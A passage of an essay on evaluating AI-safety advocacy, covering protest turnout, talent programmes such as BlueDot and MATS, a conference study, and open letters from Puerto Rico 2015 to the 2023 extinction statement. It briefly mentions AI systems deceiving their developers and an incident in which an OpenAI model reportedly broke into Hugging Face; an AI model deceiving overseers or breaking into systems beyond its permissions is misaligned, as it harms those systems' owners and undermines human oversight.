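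The Devon group fits what Trippenbach and colleagues would predict, since its members crossed half of England over a building planned near their homes. But reporters used the same word to describe the crowds at both marches, though one was mainly about the dangers of advanced AI and the other, in December, was about present harms. If local and everyday concerns mobilised people far more effectively, the December march should probably have been much bigger. Two marches can't settle this, since the weather, the publicity and each group's mailing list also affect turnout, and some people may have gone to both.

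Turnout also fell far short of the number of people who had signed up. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if 1,000 people marched in November and all of them had joined in September, they would be at most 5% of the new supporters. Many supporters presumably lived too far from London to come, and a low rate is normal for any campaign. Still, the size of a mailing list is a poor predictor of turnout.

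PauseAI UK's plans depend on continued growth. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its work, includes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, protests growing at that rate would reach about 710 by late November, which is consistent with "hundreds", and a million by the end of 2032. A commenter on the review compared this growth rate with a forecast that AI would outperform top experts by February 2029. A march at that point would draw about 10,600 people. To succeed before then, protests would have to grow much faster or work with far fewer than a million people.

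Smaller groups can lobby legislators directly, and the results are easier to trace. Before the February march, PauseAI held a weekend event for its supporters. One guest was Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and a main architect of the EU's AI Act. He argued that the act's code of practice could be extended to cover AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several attendees have since met their own members of the parliament. These meetings go further than any step recorded in exit surveys, but the supporters who gave up a weekend may have been the most likely to ask for a meeting anyway.

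A meeting does not change policy by itself. More than a hundred British parliamentarians who support ControlAI have gone further by putting their names to a position, but an evaluator would want to know which of them already held that view before ControlAI approached them. The evidence linking the marches to political action is weaker. Anadolu Ajansı notes that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI law and an independent regulator, which is close to what the marchers want. But the committee cited the risk to human rights as its reason, and the agency's report does not connect the recommendation to a protest.

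Campaigners could make such links easier to check by recording each legislator's position before the first meeting and exactly what they asked the legislator to do. PauseAI's work in Brussels could provide a test, since the group hopes to work with Benifei on extending the code. If a later version covers internal use, an evaluator can ask his office and the drafters whether the supporters' meetings contributed to the change.

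## Career changes after conferences, workshops and courses

Organisers who recruit people to work on AI risk can make a difference with a few dozen newcomers, because the field is small. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well.

An event can increase the number of people working in AI safety by attracting people who would otherwise have done something else, or by keeping people who would have left. It can also help people who would have entered the field anyway to do so sooner. A count of alumni with jobs in AI safety combines these effects and includes people the event did not affect.

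Redirecting someone's career usually adds more work than helping someone start sooner. Suppose a course redirects 20 people and lets 85 others start six months sooner. Over ten years, the 20 add 200 years of work and the 85 add about 43. For somebody who thinks only the next two years matter, the totals are 40 and about 43. This helps explain why Kidd, who expects human-level AI within a few years, sees speeding people up as the main purpose of MATS.

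Real careers are harder to attribute to a single programme. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for recruitment at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collected several people's stories, including Hobbhahn's, for a post that encourages others to take up this kind of work. Somebody handed Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied computer science and machine learning to prepare for AI safety, began research on the side in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. He then decided that AI systems deceiving their developers was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he started Apollo. MATS may well deserve the credit he gives it for Apollo's existence, but he had already been heading for the field for more than seven years when he joined.

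Another of Bergal's cases, Max, had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but did not know that anyone was working on making it safe. At a retreat in 2022 he met someone who offered him a teaching post on a machine learning bootcamp. He had expected to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed for six weeks. The post led to an internship and later a job. Max can only guess how long he would have taken to find the field by himself, so it is unclear whether the retreat changed the direction of his career or only sped up a change he would have made anyway.

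### What people in the field remember

In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on AI and other catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their career, without suggesting any.

| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
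|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

In total, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. She concludes that deliberate efforts make a large difference to people's careers, including the careers of those who go on to do very valuable work.

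Respondents had to come up with the names themselves, so this is better evidence than a form that asks whether a conference was influential. But they may have known that a major funder of their field was asking, and the 60% partly reflects how much that funder pays for. If one funder supports most of a field's groups and conferences, its grantees will appear on most people's lists even if other programmes would have done just as well.

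The survey also left out people who had come across the same programmes and gone into something else. To measure how university groups affect careers, an evaluator would need to know what share of their members entered the field, and what share of similar students did so without a group. Suppose 400 keen students joined groups and 80 of them, or one in five, now work on AI risk. If one in twenty similar students without a group did the same, the groups redirected about 60 people, but if one in five did, the groups redirected nobody. A survey of people in the field would look the same in both cases, because 80 people would truthfully say they first heard the arguments in a group.

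Anyone a group put off would also be missing. Bergal acknowledges that this kind of work can do harm, but expects it to do good when thoughtful people who know the field run it.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to join the field, and with seven leaders of organisations and recruitment specialists. Unlike a list of past influences, the 18 interviews can show what obstacles people face after they become interested, though not how often they succeed.

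The low figures for MATS and the online course don't show that these programmes failed, because both were new in 2023 and people often pass through several programmes. Adam, another of Bergal's cases, joined a Harvard student group's reading group based on AI Safety Fundamentals, so he could have credited the course, the student group or both. He then met a researcher at one of the student group's retreats, did MATS at that researcher's organisation and stayed on there.

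Bergal suspects that in-person events work by making a career change feel like a real possibility to people who had only read about the subject online. The stories she collected fit this explanation, but she chose the people who told them because she thinks highly of their work, so the collection could hardly have included someone who enjoyed a retreat and then returned to an unrelated job.

### BlueDot's 123 alumni

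BlueDot followed everyone it had accepted onto its 2022 course on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), including those who never entered the field. It had received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. Using their CVs and application forms, it estimated that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later it searched for all 342 online and sent out a survey. It found 123 working on AI safety more or less full time.

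| Group | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety about two years later | 123 | 36% |
| Increase since the start of the course | 105 | 31% |
| Had shown no interest in such a career when applying | 20 | 6% |

BlueDot gives the first share as 37%, but 123 divided by 342 is 36%. Of the 105, 85 had already said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot thinks the course sped them up and made them better at their jobs. The other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't planned one at all. BlueDot says in one place that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, and in another that none of them would. If BlueDot's judgement is right, the course's effect on the size of the field is at most about a sixth of the headline number.

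That judgement could be too generous. Somebody who applies for a course on AI alignment is probably already interested in the subject, even with no career plan. Some of the 20 might also have changed direction without the course after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run the course, later made the same point about prior interest and concluded that the organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

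Excluding the 85 people who already had tentative plans could also be too strict, since many people never carry out such plans. If a fifth of the 85 would otherwise have taken other work, the course changed the careers of another 17 people, nearly doubling its effect.

The number 342 also needs checking, because it counts the people BlueDot accepted, some of whom may not have taken the course. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it mostly didn't know who was attending or doing the reading. If 42 people never turned up and none of them entered the field, the share among those who did turn up was 123 out of 300, or 41%. But if ten people skipped the course and found jobs in AI safety anyway, BlueDot counted them among its successful alumni. The history on BlueDot's website gives 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, which is more than the number of offers. With 400 as the denominator,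 the headline share falls to 31%.

BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants who did not get an offer as a comparison group. Suppose it had looked them up too and found that 15% had entered the field over the same period. The gap between 31% and 15% would suggest an effect of 16 percentage points, or about 55 people. The true effect would probably be smaller, because BlueDot presumably turned down weaker applicants.

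Two oversubscribed programmes in Poland that admitted people by lottery give some idea of how large an effect is plausible. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women in Technology* (Athey and Palikot, 2026) found that one had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points after a year and the other by 11. If BlueDot had caused all 105 moves, its effect would have been 31 points, about twice the larger of these. Twenty moves would be an effect of about six points, which is much more plausible. The comparison is rough, since Polish technology firms hire far more people than AI safety organisations do.

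BlueDot's current claim is harder to assess than its old one. Its home page says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. Thomas-Walters complained that the 25% claim came with no definition, denominator or method, all of which the evaluation of the 2022 course had provided. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which is about the size of the whole field by Erwan's estimate, so either "impactful roles" include a lot of work outside full-time AI safety or only a minority of alumni count as graduates. The comparison is rough, because BlueDot also teaches biosecurity and many of its recent students finished less than six months ago.

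### A conference with a comparison group

In Bergal's survey, more people listed conferences than listed any single course. Fodor and Tidmarsh studied one conference, EAGxAustralia 2023, in two surveys about six months apart that covered 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees. Effective altruism conferences like this one cover many subjects, including AI risk.

Fodor and Tidmarsh used 20 numerical measures. Some were counts, such as how many of the movement's events people had attended and how many members they knew well enough to ask a favour. Others covered how high a priority people thought AI risk and other causes should have, or how recently they had volunteered, applied for a grant or applied for a job at one of the movement's organisations. Fodor and Tidmarsh also asked an open question about people's plans for improving the world.

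On 19 of the measures, the attendees' answers didn't change significantly more or less than the other group's. Most people in both groups gave much the same answers both times. Fodor and Tidmarsh think they can rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures. They found no consistent pattern in what people wrote about their plans.

Donations were the exception. Attendees' average donations over six months rose by 43 Australian dollars, while those of non-attendees fell by 1,263. If the conference caused this difference of 1,306 dollars (p = 0.004), it stopped people from cutting their donations by half, which seems implausible. Fodor and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to the timing of the surveys. Some Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June. The first survey covered a period that included June and the second didn't, so an annual donor would appear to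 have stopped giving. Removing three large donors from the comparison group cut the difference to 341 dollars, which was no longer significant. Fodor and Tidmarsh were right to disregard the original result, whose p-value was also above the 0.0025 required by the simplest correction for running 20 tests.

Readers gave several reasons why the conference might have worked without the study showing it, including the small sample and differences between the two groups from the start. On the scale for job applications, which runs from 0 for "never" to 5 for "one day or less", attendees averaged 2.41 and non-attendees 0.55. One reader thought the groups were too different to compare at all. The organisers replied that the study could have missed a large benefit only if attendees, unlike non-attendees, had been about to lose interest and the conference had offset that loss almost exactly. That would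 be quite a coincidence, unless people tend to sign up when their interest is at its peak.

Another objection came from an attendee, who suspected that many people there had little room to change. Some were already doing as much as their money, job or children allowed, and others had arranged their whole lives around the movement. The Australian conference may attract unusually many people in the second group, since it is the movement's main annual event there and the alternatives are a long flight away. This could explain why the averages hardly changed, but it is a weak defence of the conference, because an event can't make people more active if they are already as active as they can be.

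It may still change what they do. Another commenter had been giving away half of his income, volunteering and helping to run a local group. Discussions with others in the movement prompted him to leave his job to work on biosecurity, and he thinks he now does far more good. Most of the study's measures would barely have changed, because he was very active both before and after.

The job measure recorded when people had last applied to one of the movement's organisations, so it could have gone down even after a success. Someone who applied the week before the conference, got a job through a person they met there and stopped applying would look less involved six months later.

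### Did it keep people involved?

A conference might also be worthwhile if it stopped people from drifting away from the movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh count their results as evidence against this effect, because the non-attendees didn't drift away either. But only a few per cent of the non-attendees they contacted took part, and people who answer two surveys about a movement are probably among the least likely to leave it.

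One critic argued that the study would have found no effect even if conferences had a large one. If a movement is neither growing nor shrinking, its most active members are on average as likely to become less involved as more involved. Conferences could be keeping them active, and surveys before and after any one conference would still show no change. The organisers replied that the surveys covered the previous six months. If a conference's effect wears off within months, people should be more active in the half-year after it than in the half-year before. If the effect lasts for years, it should be visible among first-time attendees.

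The study didn't ask who was attending for the first time, which I think is its most regrettable omission. One commenter said their first conference had led to a career in movement building, while their second had been useful but changed much less. Analysing newcomers and regulars together would dilute such an effect. The organisers considered asking but decided against it, because newcomers tend to be getting more involved anyway.

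Commenters also disagreed about when to follow up. Some thought six months was too short, because they had begun collaborating with people years after first meeting them. Others thought it was too long for any effect to last. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has also found that people often can't remember their conversations when it sends follow-up surveys after three to six months.

### If only a few people benefit

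Ollie Base, who works on CEA's events team, welcomed the study but didn't expect it to change CEA's strategy. CEA mainly wants people to find better jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and he thinks that much of the value comes from just a few cases. Fodor and Tidmarsh had raised this possibility themselves. If one attendee in ten changes course because of the conference, the number of such people in their sample is about

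38 × 0.10 = 3.8

or four. Suppose each of the four moved up two levels on one of the scales and nobody else moved. The average would rise by

4 × 2 / 38 ≈ 0.2

points, which is the size of shift that the study had about a 23% chance of detecting. It would therefore probably have missed a conference that changed the lives of thirty people out of 300. If the true figure is one attendee in a hundred, there are about two chances in three that the sample didn't include a single one.

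This explains how a valuable conference could produce a null result, but it isn't evidence that the conference was valuable, because a useless one would have produced the same result. Fodor and Tidmarsh warn against letting hypothetical success stories distract from the finding that most attendees showed no detectable change. Supporters of the argument can test it. If one attendee in ten changes plans, a conference for 300 people should change the plans of about thirty. CEA could give their names to an outsider, who would check what each person had planned before the event.

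A few participants may account for most of a course's benefit. A commenter from ML4Good, which trains people for AI safety, described running a course for 15 mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 together, and said the organisers usually know roughly who those three will be. If so, comparing the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected would miss most of the programme's value. Kairos, which runs several training programmes, also assumes that a small share of people account for most of the benefit, and concentrates on roughly the top tenth in its largest programme.

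Thomas-Walters draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. The best applicants will achieve the most, but they are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cutoff. Hobbhahn's history gives this some support, since he had prepared for years before he reached MATS. But founding an organisation is a bigger step than finding a job, and strong applicants who could enter the field with little help may still need co-founders, a mentor or a push to found something in it.

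### The dispute over talent programmes

This argument was part of a larger one that *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* started in 2026. Thomas-Walters found that none of 17 programmes had published a comparison group, and that the most impressive figures appeared in recruitment and fundraising material. LASR Labs's claim that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) appears only in an appeal for donations. Programmes that published proper reports had more modest results.

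AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants so that the results wouldn't depend on who had answered a survey. It identified those who did more safety research after the camp than before and judged which of them would have succeeded without it. Arb also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, some of whom may not have needed the camp.

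Arb Research and BlueDot have both done some testing of these programmes. They compared participants' careers before and after a programme and tried to work out what would have happened without it, but relied on judgement for that second step. Neither had a comparison group, which would have replaced some of that judgement with data.

Kidd thought the camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to commission one. That is a good explanation, but it doesn't reflect well on the funders. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. He thought these investigations might be better than an independent study, because an evaluator has to understand the research to know whether it helps. Even specialists disagree about whether a standard way of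 training AI on human feedback has made the world safer.

Other commenters replied that independence is a basic requirement in most fields, and that a funder choosing between grants has a different task from an evaluator measuring what a programme caused. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, but doubted that one would be easy to hire. His point applies to judging whether a job reduces the risk. Counting how many accepted and rejected applicants later hold such jobs takes much less expertise, so an ordinary labour economist could do it.

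MATS's alumni survey suggests that the program had a modest effect on how soon people published. In the survey, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Together that is about 19 people, as the survey seems to have had about 80 respondents. MATS may have done more to speed up people's first jobs than their first papers, but these figures cover only publications.

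The value of these programmes also depends on whether the field is short of people. Thomas-Walters quotes Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone. That is nearly as many people as the whole field employs, by Erwan's estimate. Unless the number of jobs roughly doubles in a year, many fellows will have to look for work outside the field, and those who get junior research posts will often fill jobs that other fellows would have taken. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Kairos has similarly concluded that the field now lacks generalists more than researchers.

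A programme that causes no career changes can still be useful to employers. If it has already picked the best 100 of several thousand applicants, a small organisation can hire from those 100 and save weeks of interviews. Thomas-Walters agreed when a commenter suggested this, and thought an evaluator could measure the benefit by asking hiring managers what the search would have cost them. But a programme that offers only this benefit should describe itself as a recruitment service and let funders compare it with a cheaper one.

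A job in AI safety may not reduce existential risk. When Kairos announced its plans for expansion, a commenter asked how it would keep its trainees from helping AI companies to move faster, since better safety work might let a company release more powerful systems sooner. The organiser of a university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives. The organiser added that training one person who ended up advancing AI for every one who made it safer would probably still be worthwhile, because far fewer people work on safety than on advancing AI. Evaluations usually count these jobs without assessing whether they reduce the risk.

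### Newer evaluations

The dispute led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and an attempt to account for people who didn't answer. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim for one with its next cohort.

Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 and reported the results of what it called a "shallow retrospective". An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each result by hand. They found around 80 working full-time at core AI safety organisations. Kairos thinks it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the 80 had not taken part in any other organisation's programmes.

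That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can also come to the field through the news. Kairos reports that many applicants now say they first became interested because of a powerful new Anthropic model or the incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Kairos also doesn't say how many participants the 80 came from. Its largest programme, SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round alone. SPAR received 6,000 applications for that round, so it will turn away more than 5,000 people, who could serve as a comparison group.

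Kairos has also noticed that its most promising participants now start useful work within about five to nine months, compared with the one to three years it estimated when it began in 2024. It attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. A programme can't measure how much it speeds people up by comparing this year's participants with those of two years ago, because people who never attended anything may have sped up as well.

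Kairos says short residential workshops are the best way it knows to get people who already know about AI safety to take the final step into full-time work. If so, workshops will have very good placement rates, but their participants are also the people most likely to have taken that step anyway. An introductory talk will have a much lower placement rate, even if it causes more people to change careers.

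Conference organisers have been slower to publish anything comparable. Base wrote in 2024 that CEA was doing more evaluation internally and hoped to share it soon. When Robert Harling announced the dates of the 2026 London conference, he called the previous one the biggest and highest-rated so far, and one of the most cost-effective by net cost per attendee. None of these measures shows whether anybody changed jobs. In early 2026, CEA published a post reporting strong growth in the number of people it was reaching, and a reader asked in the comments whether it had considered measuring career changes. A staff member who had joined the month before to set up internal evaluation replied that careers and donations were a top priority, but described themselves as still in "learning mode".

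Organisers could begin by keeping a dated record of attendees' plans. Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend writing these down soon after an event and checking later whether attendees carried them out. At BlueDot's *Context Week*, a four-day residential event in Berkeley that ended on 3 September 2026, the 24 participants drafted memos on their career options and possible next steps. If their application forms also recorded their plans, BlueDot could compare them with the memos, then check what everyone was doing a year later. Twenty-four people are too few to estimate the rate of career changes, and some already worked in the field. But the records would show whose plans were the same before and after the event, and accounts like Max's would no longer depend on memory.

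## What expert conferences and joint statements produce

Some organisers care less about changing attendees' beliefs or jobs than about agenda-setting, which means getting experts and officials to treat a question as legitimate even if they disagree on the answer. Once they do, a researcher can put the question in a grant application and a civil servant can put it in a briefing without looking foolish.

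A survey of attendees' own views would mostly miss changes in what they believe their colleagues think. Suppose a professor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% both before and after a conference, but learns there that many respected colleagues take the question seriously. The professor would give the same survey answer both times, but might now agree to supervise a thesis on the subject. The survey would also miss effects on people who never attended, such as an official who reads the conference's statement two years later.

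Evaluators can instead trace documents, money and people from the event to later decisions, a method political scientists call process tracing. The best evidence is a record from the time in which the decision-maker gives the event as a reason. Evaluators then check what else could explain the decision and whether that other cause came first. Timing alone is weak evidence, because in a fast-moving field some decision will always follow a conference. It also helps to work backwards from a few important decisions, because organisers who list the results of their own conference rarely include the ones they regret.

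### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a new volunteer-run group, held a conference in San Juan on the future of AI, attended by about 80 people. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Elon Musk was among the speakers, and one session was about whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction.

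The main document was an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, with a list of research priorities attached. Conn (2015) writes in *2015*, FLI's review of its own year, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. The letter had more than 70 signatories by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that helped pay for the conference. Thousands more signed later.

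Eminent people were willing to sign alongside Yudkowsky and other safety researchers, but their signatures aren't evidence that anybody changed their mind, because few researchers would oppose making AI robust and beneficial. Two members of the organising committee had already chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the main American association of AI researchers, so the subject wasn't entirely new to the profession.

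Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research on the priorities in the letter. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 received a total of about $7 million in the first round, $6 million of it from Musk's donation. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and that rejections might discourage talented applicants from working on AI safety (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). It called the programme the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on the subject.

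Two years later the funder tried to work out what the programme had caused. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. But in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff identified only four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. They thought nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Another eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they hadn't examined the projects in depth. They had also become more worried that researchers might relabel existing work as safety research to get a grant, in which case some of the 43 papers would have been published anyway, but not as safety research.

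Their update also describes two possible effects on government funders, with much better evidence for the first. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, published a call for proposals with wording similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell had then argued for the wording. An evaluator can therefore check this account with a named official and against a published document. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also started a programme on "explainable" AI. Open Philanthropy thought it might be related to the publicity around the grants, but had no specific information linking them. DARPA also had its own reason to want AI systems that soldiers can understand.

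The NSF call is the clearest example of agenda-setting by the conference. It didn't depend on the official attending, and a survey of the 80 guests would have missed it.

### Did the conference lead to OpenAI?

Yudkowsky attended a conference on the risk of AI disaster and later said that "what came out of that conference was OpenAI", in an interview that Quotewise excerpts. He considers OpenAI's original plan, to share its work widely, about the worst possible response to the danger. If he is right about the cause, the conference's most important result was a company that went on to speed up AI development.

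Some evidence links the Puerto Rico conference to OpenAI's founding. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Musk as co-chair and Ilya Sutskever as research director, and both appear in the conference's group photograph. But the other co-chair, Sam Altman, wasn't at the conference, and several other events that year could explain the decision to found OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012 | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind tells Musk that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars |
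| January 2015 | Musk and Sutskever attend the Puerto Rico conference |
| February 2015 | Altman publishes an essay calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
| May 2015 | Altman emails Musk to propose a new AI lab |
| July 2015 | Musk quarrels with Larry Page, then head of Google, about whether AI will destroy humanity |
| Later that summer | Musk, Altman and several researchers discuss the lab over dinner |
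| December 2015 | OpenAI launches |

Musk prefers his quarrel with Page as the explanation. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who interviewed more than 80 people for the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*, report that at Musk's birthday party Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw", and he repeated the story under oath in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Metz and colleagues report that Musk was also angry at having lost DeepMind, in which he had invested, to Google.

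However, the quarrel doesn't appear to be the origin of the idea, because Altman had proposed the lab at least a month earlier, in an email that became public through his dispute with Musk. He wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The quarrel may have made Musk more determined, and the conference may have made him more receptive to the email, but Altman seems to have needed neither to come up with the idea.

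There is a stronger case for a broader link between warnings about the risk and the founding of AI companies. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* recounts that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky in 2010, and Metz and colleagues write that they believed their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming too commercial and wanted to build AI under tighter controls. Founders have an incentive to describe a profitable business as a way of protecting humanity, and Altman was writing to a billionaire known to fear AI. Even so, the warnings helped give the founders of three leading companies their reasons, their contacts or both.

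It is harder to say what would have happened without them. Large companies were already competing by 2015. Google had bought DeepMind for $650 million, and had paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after an auction against Baidu and Microsoft. Musk now thinks that OpenAI's founding, which was his attempt to counter Google, sped up the race, and that Anthropic's later split from OpenAI did too, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

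Anyone who credits the conference with Musk's $10 million donation to safety research should apply the same reasoning to OpenAI. The donation is more clearly linked to the conference, since Musk gave it to the conference's organiser to fund the conference's list of priorities. But OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, according to the launch announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reposted as *OpenAI Announced*. If the conference was responsible for 1% of the decision to pledge that money, its share equals Musk's entire donation.

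### Principles without a referee

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California, to find out whether people working on AI could agree on how to develop it. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. Organisers drew up a list of principles from existing reports and revised it after surveying invitees. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of the same one. Everyone then voted on each version, and FLI kept only those with at least 90% support, which left 23 principles.

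This is a good way to find out what a group can agree on, but it also favours wording that hardly anyone objects to. One principle reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Another, on "capability caution", is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered by the suggestion that superhuman AI might arrive soon. He thought this distracted people from job losses and terrorism. His signature therefore can't count as support for the claim that AI threatens human survival, but someone reading a list of signatories would not know that.

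California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar AI Principles in a 2018 resolution, which is direct evidence that they influenced an official document, but the resolution placed no duty on any company. FLI calls them one of the most influential sets of governance principles, and they may well have influenced people who later wrote others. This influence doesn't show whether developers followed the principles.

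One of the 23 principles asks teams developing AI to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Six years later, Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI and helped organise the conference, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". In his judgement, then, companies had not kept to the principle. They may have cut fewer corners than they would have without it, but nobody had set up a way to find out. The principles came with no reporting requirement, inspector or penalty. To show that the principles restrained a company, an evaluator would need something like minutes of a meeting at which managers delayed a product because of them.

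### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a more specific request, asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

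No company paused, so the letter failed to achieve what it asked for, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Tegmark said he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that a forthcoming British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI. *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) described this as a subtle change from the original goal. Organisers who say afterwards that they had a different goal may be telling the truth, but an evaluator can only be sure if they wrote that goal down beforehand.

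The case that the letter set the agenda is stronger. Axios credited it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, cited the letter when they called for a world summit on powerful AI, though they distanced themselves from its more alarming claims. Seven months later, Britain hosted such a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries promised to cooperate on safety. The members' citation links the letter to the call for a summit, but not to Britain's decision to hold one.

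In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) lists the summit, an executive order by President Biden and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act among the steps that governments took in the year after the letter. He does not say that the letter caused them. It clearly did not originate the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, almost two years earlier. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is at least as good an explanation for the summit and the executive order, since officials could try the products themselves.

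Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection and one of OpenAI's original donors, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling", as though only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial reason to oppose a pause, but his claim can still be tested. If he was right, people in AI companies should have been less willing to sign the next statement.

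On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Sutskever and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all signed. This doesn't quite refute Hoffman, because the new statement came from another organisation and was much less demanding. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune (2023) that longer statements can bury the main message and that people might object to small details. The magazine thought the lack of detail was much of the reason company heads liked the sentence, since it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything.

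Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud in her State of the Union speech that September and went on to propose an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change. Her speech suggests that she found the statement useful, but it doesn't show that the statement changed what she proposed. Still, citing an extinction warning in such a speech would have been much riskier if activists had signed it instead of the people building the technology.

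The companies whose leaders signed the statement did not change course afterwards. They broke no promise, because the statement contains none. An evaluator could compare budgets, inspectors and treaties to see whether governments now treat the risk as they treat pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement doesn't specify who should do what. The pause letter did, which made it much easier to judge and also much easier for a company to refuse.

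Later organisers have tried to win broad support for a specific demand. In October 2025 a statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group yet to sign an open letter about AI safety.

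### Why the 1975 meeting worked

FLI chose Asilomar for its 2017 conference partly because of the site's history. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The precautions ranged from good laboratory practice to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

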